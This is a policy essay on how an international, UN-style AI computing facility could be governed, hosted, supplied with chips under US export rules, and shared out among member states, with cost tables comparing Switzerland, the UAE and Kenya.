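Whoever sets the agenda decides what the members get to vote on. The EuroHPC board can appoint an executive director only from a list the Commission proposes, and can reappoint or dismiss the director only if the Commission proposes it. If the post is vacant, the Commission can fill it with one of its own officials. The Commission ran EuroHPC itself from November 2018 until September 2020. Much of the organisation's early shape dates from that period, including the choice of its first eight sites, although the board approved that choice.

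A country's decision to withdraw can shrink an organisation's budget before the country leaves. In January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the WHO. The remaining members kept all their votes, but by May the WHO's members had approved a 2026–27 budget of $4.2 billion, over a fifth less than the planned $5.3 billion, mainly because of the expected loss of American money and other aid cuts.

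Notice periods matter more where the equipment ages quickly. A state can leave EuroHPC six months after giving notice, though it still owes any payments the members had already approved. A state that gave notice to CERN in March 2027 would normally remain a member and keep paying until the end of 2028. Both periods are shorter than the four-year life of a typical set of AI accelerators.

ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor in France, has stricter rules on leaving. Members other than the host could not leave during the agreement's first ten years, and one that leaves later still owes its share of the construction costs. None of the seven members has left since the agreement took effect in 2007. But the rules did not guarantee payment. For 2008, the US Congress cut the country's planned contribution from about $160 million to about $11 million.

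### Legitimacy and the willingness to pay

Poorer countries have a good case for equal votes. They would depend on the facility more than its donors would, and its rules would determine which countries' languages get models and whose researchers have to wait for computing time. If they had no say, they would depend on a foreign committee much as they now depend on foreign companies. A government is also more likely to accept a refusal from a body in which it has a vote.

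Rich states can respond by withholding their money. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, voted by 107 to 14 to admit Palestine. American law forbade payments to a UN agency that admitted Palestine, so UNESCO lost 22 per cent of its budget. The United States lost its vote there two years later, but by then the agency had frozen hiring and cut programmes.

The General Assembly went through a slower version of this in the 1980s. In 1985 the US Congress decided to cap the American share of the UN's budget at 20 per cent, down from 25, unless votes on the budget were weighted by what each member paid. The Assembly kept its formal rule of one state, one vote, but in December 1986 it agreed that the committee preparing the budget would work by consensus. This gave the United States, as the largest payer, something close to a veto, though it still remained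 in arrears for years.

These cases suggest that equal votes on the size of the budget do not last long when a contributor is determined to override them. They are weaker evidence about access rules, which cost donors nothing extra once the machines are running. Founders could therefore give different groups the final say on different questions. Members that pay could vote by contribution on the total budget and on expansion, with a cap like CERN's to protect each of them from an open-ended bill. All members could vote equally on access, within the charter's limits on dangerous uses. Decisions about the director, suspension and closure affect everyone, and would suit the Global Fund's rule of two-thirds on each side.

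Donors have financed the Global Fund since 2002 even though recipients and their allies can block any decision, which is some evidence that donors will accept this arrangement. However, malaria medicine has no military use and threatens nobody's lead in technology. Governments might guard their control over accelerators more closely, particularly if the facility grew large enough to train frontier models.

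Splitting the questions between two groups also creates disputes about which group should decide what. If members with equal votes opened the facility to hospitals running services day and night, demand could double, and the donors would have to pay more or accept longer queues. The charter would need to link the two groups' decisions, for example by requiring that any change expected to use more than 5 per cent of the yearly hours go to both groups.

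### Preventing capture

Capture by a single state is the easiest kind to foresee, because that state would need only a large share of the votes and one or two dependent allies. Members can reverse one country's early dominance, as they did at Intelsat. Its permanent agreements capped votes and moved management from Comsat, an American company, to Intelsat's own director-general. The cap worked partly because the American share of use was already falling. It might achieve less in a facility where one country supplied the chips and paid most of the costs.

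A cap is less effective against blocs, since several members can each stay under the limit and vote together. The Global Fund's rule helps because donors cannot win a vote without support from recipients, and recipients cannot win without support from donors. It would not help much if both groups were split between American and Chinese partners, because four members in either group could then stop every decision. A charter should therefore set a default for when members fail to agree. The safest is probably to continue last year's budget and access rules, including the money set aside for new hardware.

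The secretariat could also gain control of the facility, since it knows more than members who meet a few times a year. But it needs to please whoever will fund it next. In 2021 a law firm hired by the World Bank concluded that the Bank's leaders had pressed staff to change data in a way that raised China's place in a ranking of business conditions. The Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital at the time. Its chief executive in that period rejected the findings. A director of a computing facility who needed one donor's help with the next set of accelerators could come under similar pressure over which projects to approve.

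International organisations have already tried several safeguards. Fixed terms limit how long a director can build up a following. The Global Fund's director serves a four-year term, and EuroHPC's serves four years with one possible extension of up to four more. CERN forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, and its member states promise not to try to influence the staff. This promise is hard to enforce, but it gives an engineer a legal reason to refuse a government's instructions.

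Independent inspection has stronger evidence behind it. The Global Fund's inspector general reports to the board, not the executive director, and a separate panel of experts reviews grant applications. By early 2011 the inspectors had found about $34 million missing, out of some $13 billion paid out, and the Fund published the findings. Germany and Sweden held back contributions in response, but the Fund tightened its controls and donors came back. They might not have done so if a newspaper had found the losses first. A computing facility would need inspectors who could read the machines' usage records as well as the accounts.

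Automatic penalties for unpaid contributions have worked too, though the UN also made a concession. A UN member that owes at least as much as its last two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly unless the other members excuse it. At the end of 1999 the United States was close to losing its vote and paid enough to keep it. In return for settling more of the debt, Congress demanded a lower US share of the UN budget, and in 2000 the Assembly agreed to cut it from 25 to 22 per cent. CERN has a similar rule for members that owe more than their contributions for the current and previous year combined.

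Losing a vote is a heavy penalty for smaller offences. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom to shared data, models and computing power. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations, and found that those that lasted tended to have clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence, and a way for most of those affected to help change the rules.

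A member whose ministry misreported its use of the facility might first get a warning, then lose a tenth of its computing hours for a year, and lose its vote only if the misreporting continued. The communities Ostrom studied were often small enough for people to watch each other, so her evidence applies only partly to a hundred governments sharing one data centre. Garrido-Merchán also lists Ostrom's principle that larger systems need several layers of organisation. Regional groups of users could check their own members and send serious cases to the full board.

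Founders tend to leave the rules for closure until last, but these rules can create a motive to capture the facility. If the Global Fund closes, its remaining assets go back to the donors for similar purposes. CERN's members would divide any surplus in proportion to what they had paid. Either rule could send a data centre's machines back to the countries that already have the most computing power. The charter could instead require that working accelerators go to the national centres that had used the facility, so that donors would gain nothing by closing it early.

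## Choosing the host country, operator and chip supplier

A facility's charter binds its members and staff, but not the host country's police, a contractor's home government or the officials who license chips. Any of these could stop the machines without winning a vote.

| Who could interfere | How | When users would notice | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Enter the building, cut the power, refuse visas, seize property through its courts | Within hours or months | A host agreement and a second site |
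| Operator | Close accounts, stop jobs, copy data, withdraw engineers | Within minutes, or never if it only copies data | The facility's own administrators, a second operator and keys that users hold |
| Chip and software supplier, and its government | Refuse licences, spare parts or updates | Over months or years | Spare parts and a mix of suppliers |
| Network companies and the states their cables cross | Cut, slow or block traffic | At once | Separate routes and a satellite link |

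### What a host agreement can protect

The usual starting point is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), which bars national authorities from entering UN premises without consent and from searching or confiscating UN property. It also protects the UN from lawsuits unless the UN waives its immunity. The UN's archives, and all documents it owns or holds, are inviolable wherever they are. A health ministry's files on a UN-run machine should therefore be inviolable too, even though the ministry owns them. The drafters were thinking of paper, so a new host agreement should explicitly name users' data, models and usage logs.

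A facility outside the UN system would need its own treaty to get the same protection. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the main American law on international organisations gives them only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover many commercial activities. A facility that sold computing time to companies could face lawsuits in the United States unless its treaty gave it broader immunity.

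The agreement with the host country needs a separate clause on electricity, because a data centre can run on diesel generators for days but hardly for months. Under the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement, the United States must treat the UN's need for power and water during an interruption as equal to that of its own essential agencies. Host governments can also use their control of utilities against the UN. In December 2025, Israel's parliament passed a law to cut off electricity and water to properties of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

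A host country can interfere less visibly by refusing visas. In 1988 the United States refused to let the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat enter the country to address the General Assembly, which moved its debate to Geneva. Repairs to a data centre can't be moved in the same way, because an engineer replacing a cooling pump has to be in the building. The agreement should give staff and contractors entry within a fixed number of days, whatever their nationality.

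These legal protections depend on the host's willingness to comply. In August 2024 the Houthi authorities in Yemen's capital took over the UN human rights office there and seized documents and vehicles, despite the 1946 convention on UN privileges and immunities. An arbitration clause helps in a dispute with a government that cares about its reputation, but a ruling can take a year or more. In the meantime, only machines in another country can keep providing users with computing power.

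Immunity can also leave people without a remedy. American courts dismissed claims from Haitians over the cholera epidemic that UN peacekeepers started in 2010, because the UN was immune. Patients whose records were leaked by a facility would be in the same position, unless the charter gave them an independent panel that could award compensation.

### The operator's administrators and home government

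An operator can close an account or copy a file through its administrator access, and its home government may be able to order it to do either. Richardson and colleagues call operators "jurisdictional hooks" because international law lets a state claim authority over its own companies even when they act abroad. The host country, the operator's home state and the user's home state can all claim authority over the same machine. Whose claim prevails depends on which state the company obeys and what agreements the states have with each other.

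American sanctions generally forbid American companies and citizens, wherever they work, to provide services to anyone on a sanctions list. A Swiss operator with American engineers is therefore also partly exposed to these sanctions.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is based in The Hague under a host agreement with the Netherlands, and its member states elect its judges. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people who worked on its investigations of Americans and of US allies such as Israel. The US Treasury then added the prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list.

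In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many commentators concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court, but Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending services to the ICC. It accepted that Khan had lost his access, referring to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It later told the New York Times that it had made the decision in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, they kept their email.

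In both versions, one official lost his account and the court kept its service. The public record does not establish how much pressure Microsoft put on the court, or whether the court could have refused.

Reuters reported in September 2025 that the court had paid salaries in advance for the rest of the year and was looking for other banks and software suppliers, in case the United States sanctioned the whole institution. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. The registrar told the paper that the court had to reduce its dependencies. Microsoft said it saw nothing to prevent it from continuing to serve the court.

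Replacing 10,000 accelerators is much harder than replacing office software, but for a computing facility the narrowness of the sanction in this case is more worrying. If a government sanctioned the facility's director, an American operator would probably have to close the director's account while it kept running everyone else's computing jobs. The members would keep all their votes, but the person responsible for carrying out their decisions would have no access to the system.

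The facility can limit this risk by employing its own administrators and giving only them the highest-level credentials. Contractors would get temporary, logged access. A second company, from another country, could run perhaps a fifth of the machines and practise taking over the rest once a year. Two operators cost more than one and tend to blame each other for faults, but a sole operator would be very hard to replace in a crisis.

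### How far the CLOUD Act reaches

Congress passed the CLOUD Act while Microsoft was before the Supreme Court resisting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The act covers any data in an American provider's "possession, custody, or control", but to get the content of files and messages, officials generally need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause of a crime.

A provider can ask the court to cancel the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Where there is no such agreement, the provider has to rely on judges' general discretion to weigh foreign law. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities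 without France's consent, though he said this had never happened.

Suppose a Senegalese ministry stores case files at a UN facility in Geneva.

- If UN employees run the machines, no American provider controls the files. US officials would have to ask the UN to waive its immunity.
- If an American contractor can read the files, a US judge can order the contractor to produce them.
- If an American company only sold the chips, it has no data to hand over.
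- If the contractor holds the files but the ministry holds the encryption keys, the contractor can hand over only unreadable data. The act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store.

The contractor could object that the files are inviolable under the 1946 convention. But if the order came with a ban on telling the UN, the UN would not know to assert its immunity. The operating contract should therefore prevent American companies from having readable copies.

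Encryption keys held by users protect stored data well but work less well for computing, because an accelerator normally has to decrypt data before it can use them. Newer Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted outside the chip and releases the key only after a check that the machine is running approved software. That check relies on Nvidia's own certificates. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and cheap equipment could defeat the processor protections these systems rely on. Encryption also cannot stop an operator from turning the machine off.

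### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a set of data or machines that one state keeps in another under the owner's law. Estonia, which has the best-known one, signed a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017 and keeps copies of essential government registers in a data centre there, with protection similar to an embassy's. If an attack destroyed the machines in Tallinn, Estonia could restore its records from these copies.

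The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) compares this with two other approaches. Bahrain passed a domestic law that lets foreign states apply their own law to data in designated clouds. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law with three kinds of hub, ranging from a dedicated site under the guest country's law to a shared site where that law covers only the foreign customer's workload. Governments can set up such arrangements faster than they can negotiate a treaty. But a host can repeal its own law unilaterally, so a treaty is safer for a small guest.

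A shared facility could give each member's ministry a separate partition with this status. The host agreement would then have to specify whose law applies when a job combines data from several members. The World Economic Forum recommends logging every request for access, having a joint commission review the records, and rehearsing a move to another site. It also suggests time-limited guarantees that the host won't take the capacity for itself when local demand surges. These guarantees seem especially useful for accelerators.

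Estonia's data embassy is mostly a backup of stored data. Running AI services every day would need far more electricity and a regular supply of new chips, and embassy status can provide neither.

### American export rules in December 2026

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, just before leaving office. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, and it sorted countries into three tiers: few limits for eighteen close allies, quotas for most other countries, including Switzerland, and almost no access for countries under arms embargoes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until 19 November 2026.

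The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, made the withdrawal in a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau's current system has three main parts.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to countries that the bureau lists as arms-embargoed or for national-security or missile-technology concerns. The November rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because the bureau thinks buyers there might pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports.

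An organisation headquartered in an arms-embargoed country needs a licence wherever it puts the machines. This requirement would probably apply to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai.

A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a US licence if it will provide a "significant" volume of computing to entities based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously held, since 2009, that selling remote computing was not an export.

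The user rule matters most for a UN facility. The arms-embargoed group includes China, Russia and Iran, but also some of the world's poorest countries, such as Afghanistan, Haiti, South Sudan and Sudan. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or 7.6 per cent of a facility with 10,000. Newer chips score more than twice as high, which would lower the share to about 3 per cent.

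Linked data centres count as one if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Twenty national centres with 500 accelerators each could therefore count as a single data centre once they started sharing computing time. The rule also applies when a site changes its users after delivery, so a facility that bought its chips legally would need a licence before admitting new users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case. The rule refers to "companies" in some places and "entities" in others, so a Sudanese university should probably assume the rule covers it. The bureau is taking comments until January 2027, so the UN can ask for an exemption.

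The United Arab Emirates shows how political the US export licensing system is. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the country into a group of mostly close American allies, citing its help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group. The UAE's government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI, can now get AI chips without a licence, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Other organisations in the UAE can apply for approval, but Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check that the recipient and all end users are approved. This could be difficult for a UN facility, which might have thousands of end users in a hundred countries.

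### What importing 10,000 accelerators would take

| Site | Does the location require a licence? | Consequence for a UN body |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No | It has to watch the limit on users |
| Kenya | No | It has to watch the limit on users |
| UAE | Not for the government and approved entities | It would need approval for itself and its users |
| Brazil | Yes, except for American companies | It would need a licence that Amazon or Microsoft would not |
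| Egypt or Saudi Arabia | Yes | It would need a licence |

The licence in the Brazilian row gives a UN body an incentive to rent from an American company instead. Doing so could avoid the licence, but it would expose the users' data to demands under the CLOUD Act.

A facility in Switzerland or Kenya would first tell the supplier who would own, operate and use the machines. The supplier would check every party against the American lists of restricted organisations. The facility would then estimate how much computing would go to users from arms-embargoed countries, and either keep that amount below the limit or apply for a licence. Officials have 90 days to decide on an application or refer it upwards, but this period can be paused while they ask questions. The facility would have to keep records of its users for as long as it ran the chips.

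UN lawyers could also cite the 1946 convention, which the United States joined in 1970 and which exempts the UN from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports" of goods for its official use. But a service for outside researchers probably would not count as official use. Even if it did, Nvidia or a server company would be the exporter and would face the penalties if the Commerce Department disagreed.

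In 2012 the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, was criticised for sending computers to patent offices in North Korea and Iran. The machines were far simpler than those in an AI data centre. The agency maintained that US export law did not bind it, but it stopped supplying hardware after protests from the US Congress.

A written exemption would be much safer than relying on a legal theory. There is a precedent, since American export rules already make an exception for equipment that the IAEA uses in nuclear safeguards. The exemption would also need to cover replacements, because the facility would buy new accelerators about three times in twelve years. The rules could change even during construction, as most data centres take two or three years to build and the US Bureau of Industry and Security changed its chip rules in January, July and November of 2026 alone.

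### Spare parts and updates

Accelerators keep working after a cut-off, but some break down over time. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72. At that rate, a facility with 10,000 accelerators would have about 900 such faults a year. Engineers can clear many of these with a restart, so 500 spare accelerators, costing about $17.5 million, might last a year or two.

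The IAEA has stockpiled on a larger scale, keeping 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, under a host agreement, for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. It also needed transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan has no access to the open sea. Accelerators, unlike uranium, do not stay useful for decades, so a stockpile of chips can keep a facility running through a dispute but cannot replace access to the next generation.

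Losing software updates would harm the facility more slowly. Existing drivers would keep working, but new models may not run on them and security flaws would stay open. The facility should avoid any product that has to contact its maker's servers to stay active, and should keep tested copies of everything it needs to rebuild the system.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had a kill switch. A bill introduced in the US Congress that year would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. This could make export licences easier for a UN data centre to get, because the centre could show that it had not moved its chips, but it would also let a foreign government know where they were.

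### Chinese chips as an alternative

Mixing Nvidia chips with AMD's or Google's protects against one company's shortages or prices, but not against US government restrictions. Chips from a South Korean designer may fall under those restrictions too, because American rules still apply worldwide to advanced chips that foreign companies make with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster. China is the only large supplier outside this system.

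| | Nvidia H100 (2022) | Nvidia B200 (2024) | Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 990 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 780 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | about 190 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.4 TB a second | 8 TB a second | 3.2 TB a second |

The 910C is close to an H100 on paper, and would be adequate for running a national assistant on an open-weight model. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system of 384 chips was faster than Nvidia's system of 72, but used about 2.3 times as much power for each operation. For the 10,000-accelerator facility, that would raise the yearly electricity bill from $20 million to about $46 million. It would also raise the power needed from 25 megawatts to 57, and finding that much power would be a larger problem than the bill.

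Engineers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's tools, though Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models in versions that run on Huawei's chips.

Supply is uncertain because Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, although the equivalent of 10,000 H100s is about 8 per cent of what Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Buyers also face American pressure. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips and withdrew the statement a day later.

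A facility that used both American and Chinese chips might put its American supply at risk. It would also replace one government's influence with another's, since China too can compel its companies to hand over data held abroad. The best use for Chinese chips is probably a small separate site that could keep essential services running. Founders should get the US government's position on such a site in writing before they order anything.

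### Network links

Users in a hundred countries would reach the facility through cables that other companies own. In March 2024, breaks in four undersea cables off West Africa disrupted the internet in about a dozen countries. Two months later, damage to two cables off East Africa slowed connections in Kenya and its neighbours. Governments also cut links on purpose, often during elections or protests.

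Text needs little network capacity. The national assistant for 20 million people handles about 10 billion tokens a day, or 40 gigabytes, which averages less than 4 megabits a second. A satellite link could carry this even if midday traffic were several times the average. Medical images need much more capacity. Sending 200,000 scans of 200 megabytes each would fully occupy a 1-gigabit-per-second line for almost four days, so a hospital network might do better to send the data on disks.

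Besides cables, users need a web address, security certificates and a way to log in, and American organisations supply many of these. A facility should have at least two cable routes that do not share a landing point, its own block of internet addresses, and a login system that its own staff run. Otherwise a cloud company could lock users out of a data centre it neither owns nor operates.

### Three possible sites

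Switzerland (a wealthy neutral state), the UAE (a Gulf state with cheap power) and Kenya (an African hub) make a useful comparison. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from project approval to first operation for ten countries. The UAE is fastest at 22 months, not counting any delay from the war with Iran, and Germany is slowest at 42. Their estimates don't cover Switzerland or any African country, so the figures for Switzerland and Kenya are rough assumptions. A 25-megawatt facility may be quicker to connect than the 100-megawatt sites in their model.

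The costs below are in millions of dollars a year for 10,000 accelerators. They assume electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour in Switzerland, 7 in the UAE and 15 in Kenya, and 150 staff at an average cost per person of $180,000, $100,000 and $60,000 respectively.

| | Switzerland | UAE | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to power | 36 | 22, or 28 to 34 with war delays | 42 |
| Electricity | 36 | 14 | 30 |
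| Staff | 27 | 15 | 9 |
| Repairs, software and internet | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Saving for new hardware | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Building, spread over 12 years | 29 | 21 | 23 |
| War insurance or extra backup power | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 242 | 208 | 217 |
| Cost per accelerator-hour in use | $3.46 | $2.97 | $3.10 |

The UAE is the cheapest host, but it is only 14 per cent cheaper than Switzerland because chips cost much the same everywhere. The insurance figure is 1 per cent of building and equipment costs, the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for a long war. They also cite a wartime quote of $5 million for every $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring the $750 million facility would cost $37.5 million a year, which would eliminate the UAE's cost advantage.

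Switzerland is clearly the safest choice legally. It hosts CERN and dozens of other international bodies, its courts are used to dealing with their immunities, and its location does not trigger a licence requirement for American chips. But Swiss neutrality does not guarantee that a Swiss operator is independent, so who controls the operator would still need to be checked. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and a parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

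The UAE has hosted the International Renewable Energy Agency for years, so it knows how to accommodate an international body. But it owes its supply of chips to a recent American favour, and Washington would have to approve every end user of the facility. Iran has also openly threatened AI data centres in the country.

Kenya hosts the UN's only headquarters in the global South and already has agreements with UN bodies. But its national grid has failed several times since 2023, and the stalled Olkaria project suggests that a new project there could also be delayed.

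Kenya has the strongest claim to legitimacy, because the facility would be close to many of the people it is for and would train engineers in a region with very few accelerators. Geneva would make it easier for small states to attend meetings, since most governments have diplomats there, but a Swiss site would add computing power to a continent that already has much more. Many members would probably see a Gulf site as part of the American bloc, however fair the facility's charter.

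Splitting the machines between two sites would be better than choosing one. Putting 6,000 accelerators in Switzerland and 4,000 in Kenya would cost about $240 million, including $8 million a year for duplicated staff and equipment, which is slightly less than Switzerland alone. Neither host could stop more than 60 per cent of the capacity, although an American export decision would still affect both. The Swiss site could open in rented space while Kenya builds its grid connection. The founders should order chips for each site only when the power company has committed to a date, because leaving 10,000 accelerators idle for a year would waste about $125 million, more than three times the annual price difference between Switzerland and the UAE.

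## Allocating computing time and preventing misuse

Someone has to decide whose jobs the data centre runs and which jobs to refuse. A facility with 10,000 accelerators could supply 87.6 million accelerator-hours a year if every chip ran constantly. At 70 per cent use, a cautious assumption for the first few years, it would supply about 61 million. Unused hours cannot be saved for later.

### What an equal split would give

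If the facility split this time equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about 667,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 76 accelerators running day and night. That is slightly more than a national assistant for 20 million people would need. Alternatively, it would cover about 530 runs to adapt a model to a local language, far more than any of these countries has the data for.

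A fixed block of 76 accelerators would be too small for the assistant at midday, when it needs about 210, and larger than it needs at night. A quota of accelerator-hours that a country can use at any time would work better, because demand peaks at different times in different countries (midday in Fiji is midnight in Senegal).

Differences in population are a bigger problem. Ethiopia has about 130 million people and Tuvalu about 10,000, so an equal split between countries gives each Ethiopian about 18 seconds of accelerator time a year and each Tuvaluan 67 hours. Ethiopia's assistant would need six times the country's quota, while Tuvalu's would use about 300 hours and leave the rest of its quota unused. Dividing the time by population instead would give Tuvalu fewer than 500 hours, too few to adapt a model once.

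### Six ways to divide the hours

| Method | Whom it favours | How users could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal national quotas | Small states | Passing the quota to a foreign company for a fee |
| Shares in proportion to payment | Rich members | Overvaluing gifts in kind |
| Peer review of projects | Established universities | Padding requests, or adding a partner from a poor country in name only |
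| Priority by need | The poorest countries and urgent services | Hiding existing machines, or calling every job urgent |
| Price | Whoever has the most money | Buying time early to resell it |
| Lottery | Newcomers and small teams | Entering the same project many times |

States sometimes sell entitlements they can't use. In the late 1980s, Tonga claimed 16 orbital positions for satellites through the International Telecommunication Union, although it had no satellites. After other operators objected, it settled for six and leased positions to foreign companies. A small state such as Tuvalu could do the same with its accelerator-hours unless the facility checked who was using them. The leases earned Tonga useful income, but Tuvalu might rent its hours to a company that the facility would have refused.

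If computing time is shared out according to payment, each contributor's share depends on how the facility values gifts. For example, a cloud company might donate a million hours, valued at its list price of $12 each. If the facility's own hours cost $3 each, the company could claim four million of them in return.

Peer review is the usual way to allocate time on scientific computers, and it can be slow. Slides from EU Space (2026) list a review time of six months for EuroHPC's largest allocations and one month for AI and data-intensive projects. After six months, the model a team planned to adapt may be out of date. Reviewers also tend to trust applicants with a record of similar work, which researchers without accelerators cannot build.

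EuroHPC has faster routes for start-ups and other small companies. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, they can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, with approval within four working days. The full 50,000 hours would cover 40 language-adaptation runs. Beginners can get a smaller trial in two days, after EuroHPC JU checks only that they are eligible and that the job will run. Both routes are first come, first served, which favours applicants who hear about a call early and have a proposal ready.

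Giving priority by need directs computing time to where it could do the most good, but some of the neediest ministries have nobody who can use it, so the facility would have to send engineers as well. It could also measure need from public figures, such as income per person, so that governments had less reason to exaggerate their need.

Prices can be set in an artificial currency instead of real money. Since 2005, the American food-bank network Feeding America has given its members such a currency, with more for those that serve more poor people, and let them bid for truckloads of food. A computing facility could give each country credits and charge more of them at midday than at night. A team training a model would then have a reason to wait until night, when hospitals need fewer machines. Skilled bidders would still do better than beginners.

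A lottery can be a fair way to allocate computing time if reviewers first remove the projects that wouldn't work. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. A computing facility would need to limit each team to one entry and check for teams that enter under several names.

Whatever the method, recipients may be more willing to follow the rules if they also contribute something. Garrido-Merchán warns that a shared resource is unstable when members can take from it without contributing. A country that can't pay could contribute speech recordings, translations or engineers' time.

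### Many small allocations or a few large projects

| Division of one year's time | What each receives | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 92 national quotas | 667,000 hours, or 76 accelerators | Run an assistant for about 20 million people |
| Ten large projects | 6.1 million hours, or 700 accelerators | Train a medium-sized model from scratch |
| One project | 61 million hours, or 7,000 accelerators | Complete most of the final training run for a frontier model |

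Each of the ten projects would get nearly as much computing time as the roughly 6.4 million hours Meta used in 2024 to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A group of countries could train a model from scratch on their own languages, or a weather model for a region that existing forecasts cover badly. But developers already give away better general models than Llama 3, so adapting one of those would usually be a better use of the time.

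The single project is the weakest choice. Its final training run alone would take about 69 million hours and leave everyone else without computing time for more than a year.

A mixture could avoid the worst features of each method. Out of 61 million hours, the facility might divide a year as follows:

- 30 per cent as an equal minimum, which gives each of the 92 states 200,000 hours;
- 40 per cent for public services in order of need, enough for about 40 assistants of the size above;
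- 20 per cent for two large projects that pass peer review;
- 10 per cent for about 120 quick grants of up to 50,000 hours, by lottery if too many teams apply.

Middle-income countries with strong universities would lose most from this mixture, because they would win far more computing time under peer review alone. The percentages are a starting point, and members should revise them once they have a year or two of records.

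Hours that a country hasn't used by the end of the month could go to the other groups. Some users would then run pointless jobs in the last week to protect their allocation, so the facility should judge results as well as use. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend tying renewed support for public-interest AI systems to regular reports on outcomes. EuroHPC already requires a final report within three months of the end of an allocation, and according to IZUM's *EuroHPC Access*, users who don't submit one may be disqualified.

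Reserved shares of computing time protect small users only if their jobs also run promptly. Without scheduling priority, a clinic with a large allocation could still spend the day waiting in a queue. In its position on the EU's AI gigafactories, the European Parliament asked for reserved computing time with guaranteed availability and scheduling priority for EU-funded research, small companies and open science.

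### What the rules of use must settle

CERN's convention excludes work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A similar ban would be harder to apply to AI, because armies also run hospitals and weather services. The charter could bar any project that an armed force or intelligence agency commissions, and separately ban purposes such as weapons design and target selection, whoever applies. It would need a special rule for cybersecurity, since the same model can find flaws in a user's own software or in someone else's. That rule might allow users to test only systems they own.

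Repression by member governments is a harder problem, because those governments would help choose the people responsible for refusing their requests. Suppose an interior ministry requests 5,000 hours of computing time to adapt a speech model to a minority's language. It may want to answer emergency calls in that language or to transcribe the minority's private conversations. The operator can shut down the finished model if it runs at the facility, but nobody can stop the ministry from using a copy it has taken home.

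The facility should apply a stricter test to models that users will take elsewhere than to services that run only on its machines. An independent panel, rather than a vote of members, could decide doubtful cases and hear complaints from the people affected. The panel could, for example, suspend a country's interior ministry without cutting off its hospitals.

To catch dangerous models, the facility would need both a size threshold for review and a check on subject matter. A training run of 10^24 operations would take about 694,000 hours of computing time, slightly more than one country's yearly quota under an equal split. The facility could review every run above that size without affecting most users. But a user can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model in minutes, and a fairly small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large one trained on newspapers. Reviewers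 would therefore have to examine some small projects based on their subject and test some finished models before release.

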